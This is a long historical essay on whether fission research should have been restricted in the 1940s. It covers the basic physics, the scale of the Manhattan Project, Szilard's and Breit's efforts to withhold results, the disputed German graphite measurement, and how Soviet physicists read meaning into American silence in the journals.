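# Whether nuclear research should have been restricted in the 1940s, and what the case shows for AI

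## The physics, the dates and four kinds of restriction

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Less than seven years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs powered by this kind of splitting. In those years physicists argued over whether to publish what they were learning, and governments decided whether to build a weapon from it. Once Germany no longer looked able to build a bomb, some of the people doing the work asked whether to go on. People have argued ever since over whether the research should have been restricted and whether restriction could have worked. They now cite the case in disputes about artificial intelligence, both for racing a rival and for holding back.

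Some physics has to come first, because it settles which facts were worth hiding and which steps only a government could pay for.

### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the chemical element, and uranium has 92. The number of neutrons can vary, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has 143.

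A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it and it can enter. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may then split into two roughly equal pieces, a process called fission. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), explains that the products weigh less than the original nucleus and that the missing mass is released as energy, according to Einstein's formula E = mc².

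Fission also releases two or three neutrons. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, a chain reaction begins. The average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another is called k. After n rounds, one fission has led to kⁿ fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; at exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows. If k is 2, about eighty rounds would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 and release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

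Whether k reaches 1 depends on what happens to the neutrons. The physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the US government's public account of the project in 1945, described four competing processes in its chapter *Statement Of The Problem*. A neutron can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by the uranium without causing fission, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission.

Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, while fission happens throughout its volume. Surface area grows with the square of the radius and volume with the cube, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

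Nobody knew that amount in 1940. Smyth reported that the usual guess for a uranium-235 bomb was from one to a hundred kilograms. Each kilogram would have to be extracted from at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, and no one had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. Because the mass was uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the cost was uncertain by roughly as much.

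### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium will not explode, because its uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue. Fission releases fast neutrons, but uranium-235 splits most readily when slow ones hit it. As the neutrons slow down, they pass through intermediate speeds at which uranium-238 tends to absorb them without splitting.

One remedy is to slow the neutrons down outside the uranium, in a material called a moderator. A neutron loses most speed when it hits something close to its own weight, so a moderator needs light atoms that do not absorb neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just emigrated to New York, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working alongside him, proposed setting lumps of uranium in a lattice of graphite,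 so that neutrons would slow down before they reached uranium again. Both materials had to be extremely pure, because a few parts per million of the wrong element could stop the reaction.

An arrangement like this is a reactor, then called a "pile". Smyth gave two reasons why a pile is not a bomb in a later chapter, *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*: slow neutrons act so slowly that "only a feeble explosion would result", and a pile is usually far too big to transport.

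A bomb needs a chain reaction that runs on fast neutrons, and there were two ways to get the material for one.

The uranium-235 route removes most of the uranium-238, which is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. Engineers had to sort them by weight, for instance by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers again and again, or by bending a stream of charged atoms with a magnet. Gosling notes that a single magnetic machine of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. The weapon itself was comparatively easy. A gun barrel fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and together they exceed the critical mass.

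The plutonium route uses a reactor, in which uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits at least as readily as uranium-235, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium. Plutonium was cheaper to obtain than uranium-235 but harder to make into a weapon. Plutonium from a reactor contains traces of another isotope, plutonium-240, which can set off the chain reaction before a gun has brought the pieces together. The bomb's designers instead had to use shaped explosives to crush a ball of plutonium inwards, a technique they called implosion.

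The United States pursued both routes at once. Suppressing the knowledge behind one of them would have left the other open.

### The size of the undertaking

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) summarises the resources the US programme used. The programme spent $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945. In 1944, the peak year, it used about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, roughly one in five hundred of the country's workers. Because turnover was high, around half a million people worked on it at some point.

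Most of the money went on industrial plants, and very little on research. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of which separated uranium-235, took 60 per cent. Hanford, in Washington State, which made the plutonium, took 20 per cent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. The programme was enormously expensive for a scientific project, but by Ord's reckoning it cost only as much as nine days of US war spending.

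A handful of physicists could work out on paper that a bomb was possible, and in several countries they did. But producing one within a few years required a government willing to build factories before anyone could promise they would work. For a long time, the US government was unwilling to do this. According to Smyth's administrative history in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, it had approved sixteen uranium projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total. A single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars at the time. Spending on the bomb had reached only about $15 million by September 1942, but the next three years of work cost more than a hundred times as much.

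The governments that approved the work also did not know what it would cost. In July 1941 a British expert group, the MAUD Committee, estimated the cost of a uranium-235 plant at $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times that.

### From Berlin to Nagasaki

The dates below come mainly from Gosling and from the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear energy chronology*.

| Date | Event |
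| --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium, a much lighter element, in uranium that they have bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both refugees from Nazism, work out that the nucleus has split. |
| January 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann publish. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr carries the news to the United States. |
| March–April 1939 | Groups in Paris and New York show that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and publish. |
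| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland. |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium. |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, now in England, tell the British government that a uranium-235 bomb is possible. |
| February 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovers plutonium. |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee concludes that a bomb is feasible. |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war. |
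| January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of a bomb. |
| September 1942 | Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes charge of the Manhattan Project. |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's group in Chicago runs the first reactor. |
| September 1944 | Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, reject an international agreement on the bomb. |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders. |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. |
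| 6 and 9 August 1945 | A uranium-235 bomb destroys Hiroshima, and a plutonium bomb destroys Nagasaki. |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders. |

### What "restricting" could have meant

The phrase "restricting nuclear research" covers at least four policies. Different people had the power to carry them out, at different times.

The mildest kind of restriction is withholding results, which means doing the research but not publishing it, or showing it only to trusted laboratories. In early 1939 governments had barely taken notice, so this was up to the physicists, and every leading laboratory had to agree. Szilard tried to arrange it and failed when the Paris group refused. In the spring of 1940 American scientists set up a voluntary committee to vet papers for the journals. That June Roosevelt put the science administrator Vannevar Bush in charge of a new defence research committee, and Gosling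 records that Bush blocked further articles on uranium. From then on the US government enforced secrecy for its own purposes.

Restraint means leaving work undone, and its most complete form is never starting a weapon programme. Scientists had some influence here, because they could keep quiet or decline to join, but the decision belonged to heads of government. Britain made it between the spring of 1940 and the second half of 1941. The American decision is surprisingly hard to date. The AIP chronology dates Roosevelt's commitment of funds to the autumn of 1941, the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates his approval of production to January 1942, and Ord dates major commitment only from September 1942, when Groves arrived and the project got top priority. The decision was spread over about a year, during which Roosevelt, advised by Bush and a few senior officials, could have kept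 the work at the level of laboratory research.

A government could also have stopped a programme that was already running. Only the president could order that, which means Roosevelt until he died on 12 April 1945 and Harry Truman afterwards. An individual scientist could resign, but the plants would keep running without him. The obvious time to stop was when the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. According to Gosling, they feared a German bomb until 1944, when an intelligence mission codenamed ALSOS examined the German work. A halt for this reason could therefore have come between late 1944 and August 1945. By then it could have had only a limited effect, because about half of all the spending fell in 1944 alone and about two thirds of the total went on construction. Stopping in May 1945 could have prevented the bomb's use that summer, but the factories would have remained, and thousands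 of people would still have had the knowledge they had gained.

International control means an agreement that puts the technology under shared limits, inspection or ownership. It needed at least the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea to Bohr, who put it to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. In September the two leaders initialled a note stating that the proposal "is not accepted", which Churchill later enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Less than two weeks after they rejected it, Bush and his deputy James Conant advised the US Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended international inspection. The United States made no formal offer until the Baruch Plan in June 1946, when it already had the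 bomb. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the final vote that December, which in effect vetoed the plan.

Szilard held quite different views on each of these policies. He opposed publication in 1939 while looking for money to continue the same experiments. In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote to Bush urging faster work on the bomb. In March 1945 he was drafting a memorandum in favour of international control. These positions are consistent, but they leave no useful answer to the general question of whether he wanted nuclear research restricted.

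### Justified then, or right in the end

Judgments about these choices mix two questions that Ord separates, whether a choice was reasonable on the evidence people had at the time (*ex ante*) and whether it turned out well (*ex post*). The answers can differ, since a careful decision can end in disaster and a reckless one can turn out well. Judging how a choice turned out also requires a counterfactual claim about what would have happened under a different choice, which nobody can observe.

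In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that uranium might make a bomb. After the war he said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. He had no way of knowing that in 1939, so his regret about how the letter turned out does not settle whether he was right to sign it, though people quote it as a confession of error.

People find it hard to keep the two questions apart, even when they try. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told subjects about medical decisions and gambles and how each turned out, and made clear that the subjects had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The subjects still rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the result was good. Anyone judging the choices of 1939 to 1945 today is in the same position, knowing that Germany never got a bomb and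 that the Soviet Union had one by 1949.

People are partly responsible for the evidence they have, so a decision can be reasonable on that evidence and still be open to criticism because nobody looked for more. Fear of a German bomb was a main motive for the British and American programmes, but Ord notes with some puzzlement that both countries appear to have done very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944.

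## Withholding fission results from Germany: what was tried and what it achieved

Withholding results was the only kind of restriction physicists could attempt without a government. Szilard proposed it more than three years before anyone discovered fission. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign from letters, cables and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

### Szilard's plan before fission

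Szilard fled to England in 1933 and began looking for an element that would give off two neutrons when one struck it, and so might sustain a chain reaction. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists working in this dangerous area show their results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He had already patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

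Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some suspected he had taken out the patent to make money. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Even scientists who worried about how others would use their discoveries believed secrecy would slow science and, by removing open criticism, corrupt it. Szilard predicted to Lindemann that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

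Accounts differ on the purpose of the patent. Weart treats it as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), thinks Szilard mainly wanted official attention and research money, which a secret military patent could bring because security officials and technical experts had to see it. Wellerstein also defends the sceptics, since the patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed and Szilard was starting with the wrong elements.

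Szilard eventually came to share the sceptics' view. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work, according to his *Reminiscences* in *The Intellectual Migration*. Hahn and Strassmann found fission that same month, and Szilard cancelled the withdrawal after hearing about it in January.

### The campaign of 1939

By then he was living in New York without a job. He reasoned that the two pieces of a split uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons for their charge and would throw some off. If they threw off enough, a chain reaction could follow. He wanted to reach the two people most likely to have the same thought, Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, before either published.

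Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, took the message to Fermi and came back with his answer, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. In the *Reminiscences* Szilard says that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions, so they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on the odds.

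On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that neutrons from fission might make a chain reaction possible, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists should perhaps avoid publishing on the subject. But he added that he was writing only to explain a cable that might follow in some weeks, and that nobody had agreed on anything yet. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He asked for help for a refugee colleague and mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he said nothing about secrecy.

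Joliot and his collaborators in Paris, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, saw Szilard's letter as one man's private idea. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed he had dropped it. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and detected the neutrons with Walter Zinn on 3 March. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. They estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March, as the physicists were finishing their papers, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day.

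A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether the papers should appear. Teller sided with Szilard. Fermi disliked the idea of withholding them but said he would accept the majority's wish, and agreed to have the journal hold the papers indefinitely. Then they learned of the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the important figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia could read his work while he could not read Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

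Szilard and his friends acted without waiting for Pegram. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, who knew Halban well, cabled him a detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to the journals, so that each author could prove when he had made a discovery, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

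Support came quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised to back the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers. So did John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agree to take part, and he handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, had serious doubts but drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without asking him. He apparently did not post it straight away. By early April the plan mainly lacked the agreement of the French.

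Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless. The Carnegie physicists had seen only the neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French sent one more cable, saying that Joliot favored publishing now.

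Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Weart, Pegram did not know how many laboratories had already agreed to secrecy when he concluded that it was hopeless. He later gave Szilard another reason. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber there knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard had sent Goldhaber the results himself, under a pledge of secrecy. The scheme called for this kind of private circulation, and Pegram took it as proof that the scheme had failed.

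### The case against the pact

The French physicists later recalled several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, which was unprecedented and, as far as he could tell, came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If somebody else published while his team kept quiet, the team would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team had recent reason to fear this, because an American news agency had wrongly reported that the first French paper merely confirmed the Carnegie group's result.

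Even a pact that everyone honoured might not have kept the results from Germany. Manuscripts passing between laboratories in four countries could leak, and German and Soviet physicists surely knew already that chain reactions mattered. Joliot's team in France also did not think a bomb was close, and industrial power looked much nearer to them. They pictured a bomb made of many tons of natural uranium, and they were right that it would not work. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or thought seriously about separating large amounts of uranium-235.

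Bohr shared the practical doubts, and Ord reports that he also thought complete openness in science was essential to the world's progress and secrecy a grave threat to it. Ord contrasts him with Fermi and Joliot, who he says had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. The charge fits Joliot better than Fermi, who told Szilard plainly that he thought publication was a duty but still let his colleagues overrule him in March 1939 and again a year later.

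Szilard had the better argument about risk. Withholding results for some months would have put only a few physicists' credit at risk, and his scheme protected that credit by recording the dates of their papers. A German bomb would have been a catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance of one was ample reason for delay. But Joliot's distrust was also reasonable, because the only letter he had received from Columbia's leading nuclear physicist did not mention secrecy. A letter about the plan from Fermi, Bohr or a senior American would have taken little effort, and Weart thinks it might have made the plan more plausible to the French.

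### What the April paper set off

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* a second paper, which appeared on the 22nd. They estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Columbia's figure of about two might not have done so.

In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, unaware of his letter, wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the paper appeared, and says a secret War Office project followed immediately. Weart suggests that the paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences about uranium.

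Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. The speed of the response supports the claim that the failure was disastrous, but it is harder to assess how close the effort came to success. The idea of a chain reaction was not much of a secret, since according to Ord it occurred independently to Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer within about a week. The measurement, however, took a strong neutron source and considerable skill, and Weart found that only the groups in Paris and New York were attempting it. If both had kept quiet, somebody else would have had to repeat the work.

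The pact would also have needed to last only five months, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. It does not seem absurd to hope that a handful of laboratories could have stayed silent that long. But a German programme that started five months later might have had much the same result, since it failed largely for reasons unrelated to what Szilard tried to hide.

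### Breit's committee

The United States was still neutral, and American journals kept publishing fission papers for another nine months. Szilard hoped that the government's new uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, would step in. He also suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who withheld papers, because those without a reputation had a lot to lose by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

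Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to press the government to act, telling Einstein that he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and did something about uranium. Einstein passed the warning on, it reached the White House, and the April meeting followed. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

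On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Scientists, including some in Britain, protested against the publication because making neptunium was the first step towards making plutonium.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner. Breit had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and early that month he had argued in one of its committees for censorship. His colleagues were sceptical but made him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him every fission paper before printing it. His committee would pass the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Later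 it would publish the sensitive papers too, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks, without any government official taking part, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

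Breit's plan was much like Szilard's of the year before, including its protection of priority. But Breit could write on behalf of the National Academy, while Szilard had held no position anywhere. The plan also needed only American editors, so no foreign laboratory could veto it. By then the German army was pursuing the remains of the French army, which refuted the argument that the danger was remote.

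Wellerstein thinks the earlier failure led directly to this success. He told Grace that the 1939 campaign got physicists thinking about secrecy and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Civilian officials took over that system, followed by the Army, and by 1943 it had become ordinary military secrecy, though the people who built it had expected it to be temporary.

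### The withheld graphite measurement

The secrecy campaign's best-known success was withholding one measurement. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite could serve as a moderator, and found a very low value. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper because he thought the request absurd. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication the year before, now asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

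German physicists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's value "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Many later writers have told the same story, usually attributing the German conclusion to a blunder by the physicist Walther Bothe.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) re-examined the German reports and recalculated the figures. Their argument depends on how physicists measured absorption.

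A cross-section expresses the chance of a nuclear reaction as an area, as if each nucleus were a target of that size. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and the absorption cross-section of carbon is a few thousandths of a barn, or millibarns. Physicists could not observe it directly. They released neutrons into a large block of graphite and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. Then they calculated the absorption cross-section σₐ from

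σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the scattering cross-section, which describes how readily the nuclei deflect neutrons. A short diffusion length means strong absorption. An error in σₛ carries straight through to σₐ.

In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere of graphite bricks 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source at its centre and lowered it into a tank of water. Some neutrons slowed down in the graphite, while others slowed down in the water and drifted back in. A layer of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, could block the returning ones. By comparing readings with and without cadmium, Bothe and Jensen measured how fast the returning neutrons thinned out on their way to the centre. They found a diffusion length of 36 centimetres, whereas Werner Heisenberg's theoretical estimate of carbon's absorption cross-section, 3 millibarns,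 implied 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen's own value for the graphite's cross-section was 9.2 millibarns.

To check whether impurities in the graphite explained the extra absorption, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of it and tested the 3.3 grams of ash that remained. If impurities were the cause, the ash should have stopped about 25 per cent of the neutrons passing through it, but it stopped only about 7 per cent. They therefore attributed the extra absorption to the carbon itself, and gave pure carbon an absorption cross-section of 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the project, had calculated that a reactor with a carbon moderator would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns.

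They had made two mistakes, both easy to make. First, they used 4 barns for the scattering cross-section, while a modern simulation gives 4.93. The Americans used 4.1, so wartime absorption figures on both sides were too high by roughly a fifth. Second, they missed boron, which ruins graphite even in traces. They looked for impurities in the ash of burned graphite, but some of the boron had escaped as a gas during burning. Bothe had ruled boron out because a colleague's analysis of another graphite sample had found none, and because he assumed that anything that survived the manufacturer's furnace would survive a much cooler fire. Nobody fully understood how the boron escaped until the 1950s.

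Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with the modern scattering value. All figures are in millibarns.

| Material | Wartime value | Corrected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens graphite, the purest Germany made in quantity | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, early grade (AGS/AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite (DCC) | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, reactor grade of late 1942 (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
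| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe, 1941); 4.9 (Fermi's group, 1942) | 3.2 |

Pure carbon accounts for 3.2 millibarns of each corrected figure. Impurities account for the rest, about 4.5 millibarns in the Siemens graphite and 0.9 in the best American grade. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, had measured the boron and cadmium in the Siemens graphite from the light it gave off in an electric arc. When Park and colleagues simulated pure carbon with those impurities added, they also got 7.7 millibarns, which independently supports the corrected German figure. Bothe was therefore right that the Siemens graphite was unsuitable, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

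This also casts doubt on Fermi's secret result, which Weart treats as correct. Anderson and Fermi measured an absorption of 3.0 millibarns, very close to the modern value for pure carbon. But their sample was several tons of commercial graphite, almost certainly one of the two American grades whose corrected values are 5.2 and 5.5. Park and colleagues conclude that experimental errors made the result too low. The usual method, which Fermi had devised in 1935, relied on cadmium absorbing only slow neutrons. Cadmium also absorbs some faster ones, which made the graphite's absorption look weaker than it was. When Fermi's group repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

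The two accounts are consistent if we separate what the physicists believed from what was true. In 1940 the Columbia physicists believed that graphite absorbed very few neutrons, and, as Weart says, they kept this belief secret. But it was too optimistic about the graphite they had. In January 1941, about two weeks before Bothe's experiment, Fermi ran into the same puzzle of boron missing from his ash. Szilard guessed that the boron had escaped as vapour, but a physicist at the graphite manufacturer told him this was unlikely. That February Szilard thought that heavy water and beryllium looked more promising. A purer supply of graphite solved the problem. In the winter of 1941–42 American physicists learned that a Pennsylvania refinery produced an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. In May 1942 a test pile built with this graphite reached a k of 0.995.

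If German physicists had read Fermi's number, they would have seen that it agreed with Heisenberg's estimate and contradicted Bothe's, and that might have sent someone to look for boron. But Hanle reported boron anyway in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of the project in February 1942 acknowledged the boron and still ruled out carbon, on the ground that producing anything purer was practically impossible. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for steel.

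Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a favourable result on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that could have used it appear not to have noticed. This is only a partial test of what publication would have done, because a paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, would have had more readers.

The main evidence on the other side is a 1947 letter to Heisenberg from Erich Höhne, a former director at the Siemens works, who wrote that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably true. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne meant purifying it by stronger heating, which removes many metals but leaves boron behind. Joos had tried to remove boron from graphite by heating it in 1940 and failed. A few purer samples would not have been enough anyway, since the first American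 reactor needed hundreds of tons of graphite.

Their account is persuasive about quantity, but less so when they call the German choice deliberate and rational, because nobody in the project seems to have asked the manufacturer what it could do. A believable foreign result might have made someone ask. Still, Weart's scenario now depends on German industry solving a problem for which it had neither the coke nor the technique, so the secret looks far less important than it did in 1976.

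Szilard's withheld paper of February 1940 may be a better example of a secret that mattered. It would presumably have revealed the lattice arrangement, which he had worked out in July 1939. According to Ord, the Germans mostly used layers of uranium and moderator, which slowed their work, and did not try a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until 1943. A better arrangement would also have helped in reactors that used heavy water, and it would not have required purer graphite.

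### Two papers on plutonium

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". He had worked out how a reactor would make plutonium, which was then undiscovered, and predicted that plutonium would undergo fission. He did not realise that this was a route to a bomb. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of the possibility, and Szilard persuaded Turner to have the *Physical Review* hold the paper.

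About three weeks later the same journal published the neptunium letter, which gave experimental evidence for the first step of Turner's argument. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and, in Weart's account, failed to see the connection with fission. Voluntary secrecy at that stage depended on authors recognising that their own work was dangerous, and these two had no reason to. Breit's committee removed this weakness by asking for every paper related to fission, whether or not its author thought it dangerous.

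Printing Turner's paper at once would have gained the Germans a few weeks at most, since Ord reports that German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940. Weart's belief that the paper could have been an essential clue for them is therefore doubtful. The neptunium letter had been out for about a month by July and could in principle have helped them, though Ord thinks it went unnoticed in the countries that had not yet made the discovery. The Germans later made neptunium themselves and published the fact in 1942. They also looked for plutonium but failed to find it because their neutron sources were too weak.

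Withholding Turner's paper may have made more difference to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists first learned about plutonium from spies in 1943, and only afterwards found the neptunium letter, which a prominent journal had published three years earlier. They might have overlooked Turner's paper too, had it been published, but it would have been harder to miss because its title mentioned atomic energy from the common kind of uranium.

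### What secrecy gave away

Soviet physicists noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and took this as evidence of secret work, though the sources disagree about when. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates this to 1940, when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("In 1913 the Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born") gives 1942. Flerov, a nuclear physicist then serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

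The later date, 1942, is more likely. Breit's censorship began only in June 1940, so anyone who inferred a secret program that year would have had only a few months of missing papers as evidence. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* still based its case for military work on uranium on what the journals did contain, citing "numerous recent research papers", most of them published abroad. Someone else may already have noticed the gap, but the 1942 account is tied to a named person and supported by a letter.

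Flerov's inference did not start the Soviet bomb programme on its own, since Moscow also had spies' reports by the time the State Committee of Defence (1942) officially launched the project by decree on 28 September. But the silence gave a Soviet physicist an argument that needed no spies, and it pointed to the most valuable fact, that a serious government thought the work worth hiding. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could have avoided giving this away. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but physicists who had moved to secret work presumably had few of those left to publish.

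Secrecy also kept mistakes from being corrected, as Fermi's and Bohr's view of science implied it would. The German army sent its physicists' reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. The British also mismeasured graphite and dismissed it as a moderator until the Americans told them of the error. If Fermi had published his graphite result in 1940, the British would have had a reason to check theirs.

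### Grace's verdict

Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, she found it unclear whether Szilard meant the 1934 patent to hide the chain reaction or to interest the military, and judged that it did neither. His other efforts were more successful. He caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and apparently encouraged others to do the same. MIRI says that the effort largely ended with Joliot's refusal, but this seems inaccurate because the graphite value, Turner's paper and Szilard's own reactor paper all date from the following year.

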